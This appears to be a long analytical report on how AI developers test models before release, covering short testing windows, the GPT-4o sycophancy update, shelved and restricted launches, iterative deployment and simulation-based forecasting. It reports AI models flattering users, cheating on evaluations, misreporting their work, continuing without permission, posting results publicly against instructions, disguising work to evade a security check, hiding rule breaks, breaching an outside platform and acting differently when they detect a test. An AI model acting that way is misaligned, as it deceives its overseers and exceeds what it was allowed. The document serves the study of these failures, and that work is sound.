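Short testing periods tend to make a model look less capable, since drawing out its abilities takes effort. METR acknowledged that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. It expected better performance with more effort, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had estimated that o3 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, a figure better read as a minimum.

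A short testing window can also prevent an evaluator from reaching any result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later, though miclchen notes that Apollo had less time than that to test. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided to give no formal assessment. This decision was not a finding that the model was dangerous. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's conclusion, which left one fewer independent check on whether the model deceives people.

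In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave safety testers only days with its most powerful models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised the report. A current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety and relied on automated tools and tests of near-final models.

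Automation can save time without weakening a test, so the fall from six months to days overstates the loss, but it does not replace slow work such as an uplift study. The documented testing periods partly support the Financial Times report. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, but 15 days or more with o3, which launched the same month the story ran. OpenAI's card for o3 also covers biological and chemical risks, so the remaining disagreement is about how thorough those tests were.

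Some testers made similar complaints in the July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they were getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they could not run large tests before launch. These accounts include no figures for particular models, and SecureBio had 18 days that autumn, so not every later testing period was so short.

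Cost can be as much of an obstacle as time. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would cost him $50,000 to $100,000.

METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which more days would not have solved either. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. It considered none of these figures robust. METR also warned that future models might learn to evade a developer's monitoring, and that evaluators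 could not rule this out with ordinary tests before launch. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A launch can also affect how a company weighs the results it has. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

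The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it in the launch process. The company launched the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later admitted that launching it was "the wrong call".

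The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and the tests measured approval, among other things. A model that had learned to please people would score well whether or not its answers were good for them. User approval is also a measure of commercial success, and in this case OpenAI gave it more weight than the testers' doubts about behaviour that could harm users.

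OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account, so the episode is poor evidence that testers ran out of time. The bigger problem was which results could block a launch. The blocking tests then mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It promised to let deception and hallucination block future launches, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch.

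### The case for linking tests to a launch

The same episode suggests a reason to keep tests and launches together. A company can easily ignore a test result if no decision depends on it. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect a user's attitudes back. Both are close to sycophancy, but this research was not yet part of the launch process, so nobody had to consider it before approving the update. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the process afterward.

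A launch also gives testers and engineers a deadline, and gives the developer a reason to assign people to the work. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed a version without guardrails, access to the model's written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, and OpenAI supplied them all. OpenAI also changed GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of SecureBio's first findings. It might have fixed the problem without an imminent release, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

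Safety concerns do sometimes delay a launch. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model planned for release the following week. The delay, the model's second, was meant to allow more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

Test results also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI launched the model on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations. It reserved the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra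 debuts* (2026).

OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, so test results can affect decisions other than whether to launch. A launch also creates pressure to give those results less weight, since sales staff, customers and investors may all be waiting for the product.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The argument for the link faced a harder test in September 2026, when results stopped a major release altogether. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said that it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

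Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less likely than before to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between these tendencies. Customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are limits that the user or the company has set.

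The decision supports the argument that a launch gives test results influence. OpenAI gave up a planned product at a commercially awkward moment, partly because of deception. Less than two years earlier, it had mostly tracked deception in its tests rather than blocking launches over it. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The remark suggests that the prospect of a launch raised the standard the model had to meet.

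It also suggests that a model can fail the standard for release and still be acceptable for some internal purposes. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. Shelving this version protected customers from it but did not determine how OpenAI's own staff could use it.

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious, and less to lose by cancelling the launch than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, the company had added two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, and it had others in development. It was also under heavy scrutiny because its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Days before the announcement, it had paused training and other work with its most capable models because of an incident involving a different model. Any of these may have made the launch easier to cancel.

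None of these cases has a comparison group. To measure the effect of a launch date, researchers would need to compare similar models that the same company tested with and without one, and count the problems testers found in each. The known cases differ in too many other ways, including the models' abilities, the testers' methods and the public pressure on the company. They are also a biased sample. Users notice a sycophantic update, but a problem that testers quietly fix, or that nobody finds, may never become public. The cases therefore can't show how many risks companies have missed because of short testing windows, or whether OpenAI would have acted on the GPT-6.1 results if it had not planned a release.

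The next model in the series shows what OpenAI was willing to release seven weeks later, though it is not a clean comparison either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI promoted its performance on professional work against Anthropic's most powerful Fable model. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. That weakness resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model, so it does not show how much OpenAI had improved the model's honesty in those seven weeks.

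## Release as a way of finding risks

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the company recognised the problem only once the public was using it. OpenAI argues that some risks will always appear only in public use. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. This makes release part of the search for risks, as well as a decision made after searching for them.

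### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. A developer that expects a leap can learn little from today's models, so it can only practice by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, a developer can learn a lot about the next model from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

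One argument for using release to find risks is statistical. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, whereas a million sessions of ordinary use would produce about ten cases. Users also bring tasks that no tester thought of, so a longer test might not help. However, those ten failures would affect real people or companies before the developer could fix the problem.

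OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt. Its *Our approach to AI safety* argues that first-hand experience with the tools has brought people into the debate about AI more effectively. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it must also make the systems themselves safe.

The argument rests on four premises, some of which OpenAI leaves unstated:

| Premise | Why the argument needs it | What follows if it fails |
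|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Lessons from one model have to apply to the next | A dangerous ability may appear with no weaker version to learn from |
| The developer can see failures | It can't learn from what it doesn't notice | It may mistake a lack of reports for safety |
| Early harm is small and reversible | The lesson has to cost less than it is worth | The lesson comes after the damage |
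| The developer acts on what it learns | Knowledge alone protects nobody | Each release adds risk without reducing the next one's |

The third premise is weaker than it may seem, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Anthropic cut off access to Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 because of US export controls and later restored it for some American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An attacker who had already used such a model to write a working exploit would still have the exploit.

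OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit access to trusted users, or release technologies the model has developed instead of the model itself. Iterative deployment therefore doesn't commit the company to selling every model to everyone.

### The long-running model of July 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on July 20, 2026, gives an example of learning from use. It describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use the model under monitoring.

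Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one internal test, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. In another case, it disguised part of its work to get past an automatic security check. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured such behaviour. Many of the company's safety controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to a result nobody would have approved.

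OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

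This evidence comes only from OpenAI, which published no figures for the replays. It also acknowledged that the model might not misbehave in the same way twice, so a replay without an incident doesn't prove that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case supports the premise that real work exposes failures that tests miss. But OpenAI learned this from monitored internal use, so the case doesn't show that it needed a commercial launch to find the problem. It could watch a small group closely and stop the work at once, and both are harder after a launch. Even with its restricted Mythos models, Anthropic lets some security customers keep agreements under which it stores none of their data, though it otherwise requires 30 days' storage for safety monitoring.

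Anthropic had a similar experience with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, it held the model back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. It found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and opened the model to wide internal use on February 24. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Monitoring and staff reports revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions, and Anthropic changed its training in response. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

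Anthropic gave several reasons why the 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long sessions, rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of records, and limiting access to a small group had made the review safer but less varied. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, so here too the company learned more about the model's misbehaviour from its own staff than from outsiders.

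Public use can still reveal problems that internal use can't. Employees who use a model for programming are unlikely to discover how it affects a lonely or distressed person. A developer can look for some of these problems by running users' past conversations through the new model, but this doesn't show how people would respond to the new answers.

Internal use can also affect the outside world, and can do serious harm. OpenAI's model published a faster method for training a small language model, as part of a public contest. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

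Developers can learn as much from a failure during testing as from one after release. After its agents breached Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into a test for unauthorised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra passed that test.

### Objections to learning from release

Critics of iterative deployment dispute OpenAI's account of its history. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It let a few news outlets try a demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI now says it was overly cautious because it expected a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

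Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the release and rejects this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the launch was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold a model back.

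The order of events supports Brundage's description of GPT-2 as a staged release. His point about the burden of proof is an inference from how OpenAI describes those events. In the same document, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, which is evidence against his inference. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The lack of serious harm from GPT-2 doesn't show that OpenAI's caution was a mistake. thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew the outcome in advance, and that critics were demanding an immediate open release that OpenAI could not have reversed. A staged release let the company check whether its fears were justified while it could still stop.

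Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questions the assumption that models will improve gradually. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. A later model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, gives his objection some support. Anthropic described it as a larger jump than most of its previous releases, and it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

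A developer can't always keep the jump in ability from one model to the next small, but it can expand access gradually, starting with a few users it can monitor. This answers part of Trager's objection, but it doesn't help if safeguards that worked on the last model fail on the new one in a way that monitoring also misses.

thezvi broadly accepts iterative deployment for current models, but only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks that a developer can afford to move faster when it keeps control of the weights. His more distinctive objection is that a release affects more than its users. ChatGPT set off a surge of investment in language models and helped turn OpenAI into a product company, and a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready puts pressure on competitors to do the same. A developer could learn a great deal from a release and still leave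 itself, and its rivals, with less time to apply the lessons.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objects that users bear the risk. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed to do it. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the policy an excuse for releasing systems without first isolating and testing them properly. Chaudhry's comparison is too sweeping, since drug companies also test unproven medicines on people. But they need the volunteers' informed consent and a regulator's permission, and the users who received the sycophantic GPT-4o had given no comparable consent.

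OpenAI replies that testing before release remains essential and that users also gain from the product. This is a reasonable answer for people who choose to use a model and can judge its flaws, but a weaker one for third parties, such as a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. These third parties get none of the product's benefits in exchange for the risk, and they had no say in the release.

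### Limited release

Limited release is a compromise between keeping a model inside the company and selling it to everyone. The developer learns from outside use, chooses who gets access, and can require those users to take precautions. But it learns less about how the general public would use the model, because carefully chosen users are unlikely to behave like ordinary customers or criminals.

Some limited releases are purely for testing. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply by January 10, 2025, to examine its next models. They could build new evaluations or show, under controlled conditions, how a model might cause serious harm. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing. Two releases in 2026 had mixed purposes.

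#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and did not offer it to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic made this decision separately from its safety framework, which did not require the restriction.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme, names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work, such as finding flaws in their own systems. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.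 Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other companies developed similar models. It also planned to use its findings to prepare later models and their safeguards, and promised a public report within 90 days. But the programme was a poor test of safeguards for the public, because Anthropic trusted the partners and so used its classifiers to monitor cybersecurity requests, not block them. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model instead.

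The first report came on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

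These results are much more informative about the world's software than about the model. In the update, Anthropic gave no figures for how often its monitoring had detected misuse or how often the model had exceeded its instructions. The main lesson was still relevant to release decisions. If finding flaws is fast and fixing them is slow, attackers with a similar model have a long time to exploit them.

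The restriction revived the argument over GPT-2. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users were asking whether the warnings were marketing, with some recalling GPT-2. The developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2026 that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Anthropic had more concrete evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

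In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic explained that publishing a flaw before a fix is widely installed would help attackers, and that many of its reports were still recent.

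The problem remained five months into the project, when the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 (0.8%) had led to a fix. Only 2,736 of the findings had reached Anthropic's public record of disclosures by then, and about 7% of those had been fixed. These low rates don't establish whether the remaining findings were wrong.

The label "Preview" described an early product more than a test. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, but from the start it had set a later price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants could use the model through the major cloud services. The partners were doing real work, and Anthropic named no test result that would determine whether they kept access.

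The model's successors became a regular product line. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later that month, it offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The short interval suggests that much of the safeguard work was already under way, and it is unclear how much the partners' experience contributed. By November, vetted organisations could buy Mythos 5.2 for less than a third of the preview's price, and Anthropic had announced that Glasswing members would move to a permanent access tier.

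#### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted part of a product instead of a whole model. On September 1, it announced that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a small group of alpha testers, who try early versions of software. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

Better refusals had reduced the risk but not removed it. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the product's other safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first. It could learn how often this happened from wider use of the ordinary product, and adjust the safeguards. The alpha testers could show how useful the advanced functions were to defenders, but a small trusted group would provide little evidence about how criminals might misuse them.

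The arrangement also had a commercial purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The testers were therefore also early users of a product OpenAI intended to sell more widely. OpenAI promised in its September 1 announcement to publish details of its own tests in the system card, but unlike Anthropic, it did not commit to a public report on what the first users learned.

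## Predicting a model's behaviour from earlier users' conversations

Under iterative deployment, a developer learns from a model's users only after exposing them to the model. Deployment simulation provides some of that evidence before release. The developer takes conversations that people have had with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), and the company now uses it before some launches.

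### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to release model X while people are using model Y. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each message and everything before it, and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each of these openings, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
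4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each category, and measures how common each one is among the replies. These rates are the forecast, and they can inform the release decision.
5. If OpenAI releases X, it grades real conversations with X in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X→Y) is the share of X's replies that fall into c when the openings come from conversations with Y. The realised rate, r_c(X), is the share of X's replies that fall into c after release. The method treats r_c(X→Y) as an estimate of r_c(X). For example, if X answers 100,000 openings and the graders flag 20 replies as harassment, OpenAI would expect 20 cases per 100,000 replies after release.

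Each simulation covers only one reply from X, with no user response to it, so it may miss problems that build up over a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The team left out business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover only part of how people use these models.

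Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing search results. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later predictions.

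The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. These prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. When the real rate in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while the challenging prompts got it right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors were in extremism, a very rare category. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompt method predicted no change there. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. The Decoder's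 *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% without mentioning that it covers only large changes. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the prompts in 16 of 27 (59%).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-model pairs. A high correlation is easier to achieve when some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, as they were here, because a forecast only has to put each category in roughly the right range.

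On average, the simulation's forecasts scored no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). The team scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of cases. If the forecast rate is q and graders find K cases among N replies, the score is −[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that were more stable.

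OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer can't tell when to trust the simulation over the old figures.

After the team corrected two errors, the simulation scored better on average than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The team does not count this result as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, the only ones it registered before the release, did not significantly beat either simpler method.

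### The largest error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release, according to a test the team ran afterward.

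The study measures such errors by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. Here the error is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. A perfect forecast would score 1, and the error would be the same if the two rates were reversed. The study adds half a case to each count so that a category with no cases doesn't produce an infinite error.

The table compares this forecast with some others. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

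| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |

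OpenAI would have predicted the rate of calculator hacking much better by assuming that it would not change. The forecast implied a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. The absolute gap was small, about one reply in 3,000. The simulation scored worse overall than the previous model's rates did, but without this error the two methods would have been almost level.

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating again after the release, with GPT-5.4 answering openings from its own conversations. Any gap between the rate in this second simulation, r_c(5.4→5.4), and the real rate must come from the setting, since the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between r_c(5.4→5.4) and the original forecast, r_c(5.4→5.2),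 which used GPT-5.2's conversations, comes from the change in conversations.

The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The two kinds of error multiply, so the setting must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and has since fixed it. The smaller effect of changing conversations is encouraging, but the study covers only successive models in one series, and users may change their habits more when a model can do something new.

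In many categories, rates varied more from week to week while a single model was available than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Conversation openings from the most recent weeks may therefore give better forecasts than those from a longer period.

Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to predict that the model would produce disallowed content about as often as GPT-5.5, with 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which it judged too small a change to affect the model's overall risk. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the typical error was only 1.2×, which suggests that the setting had become more realistic.

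OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but these later improvements changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the real rates. The fifth step, which is meant to hold the developer to its predictions, was therefore missing for that model. OpenAI had also suggested that some of GPT-5.5's worse results might be false alarms. The review *GPT-5.5* objects that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it has done so. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the attention to real conversations, since for most harmful content the typical rate matters more than whether a determined user can force a failure.

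### Evaluation awareness

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises evidence from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and less common when they induced it. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists tests that resemble deployment among the possible remedies.

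Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in conventional tests, real conversations and simulated ones. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each record came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
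|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | Within 2.6× of the real rate |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | Within 2.6× of the real rate |

The conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

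This is strong evidence that the simulation removes obvious clues that the model is being tested, but the experiment was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model would see replies written by a different model. Awareness can also be low because the simulation leaves out something that happens in real use. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. The commenter suggests that such surprises are rarer in simulations without realistic tools, so models show less awareness there than in real use.

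Two of the measures also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning. The same problem affects the forecasts, because the graders read the reasoning to detect many kinds of deception. If a future model's reasoning reveals less, its measured rate of deception could fall even if its behaviour has not improved.

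OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the improvement may be due to graders seeing less evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research had a related problem with its own conventional tests of Astra. Transformer quotes it as saying that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence either way, given the model's higher evaluation awareness.

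### Rare and severe harms

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would say little about harms that are very rare. Suppose a model causes some harm in a share p of its replies. The chance that n independent replies contain no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers find no cases, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is approximately e^(−np). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n.

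| Replies without a single case | Highest rate consistent with the result (95%) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

If a product wrote 100 million replies a day, a test that found no cases of a behaviour in a million replies would still be consistent with up to 300 cases a day. That rate may be tolerable for made-up facts, but not for effective help with a biological weapon. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

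The bound also assumes that the graders catch every case. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6/n. When searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, the team assumed that the audit would reliably find a problem only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 replies, these assumptions raised the lowest rate the audit could rule out to about 1 in 35,000, or roughly 20 expected cases. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

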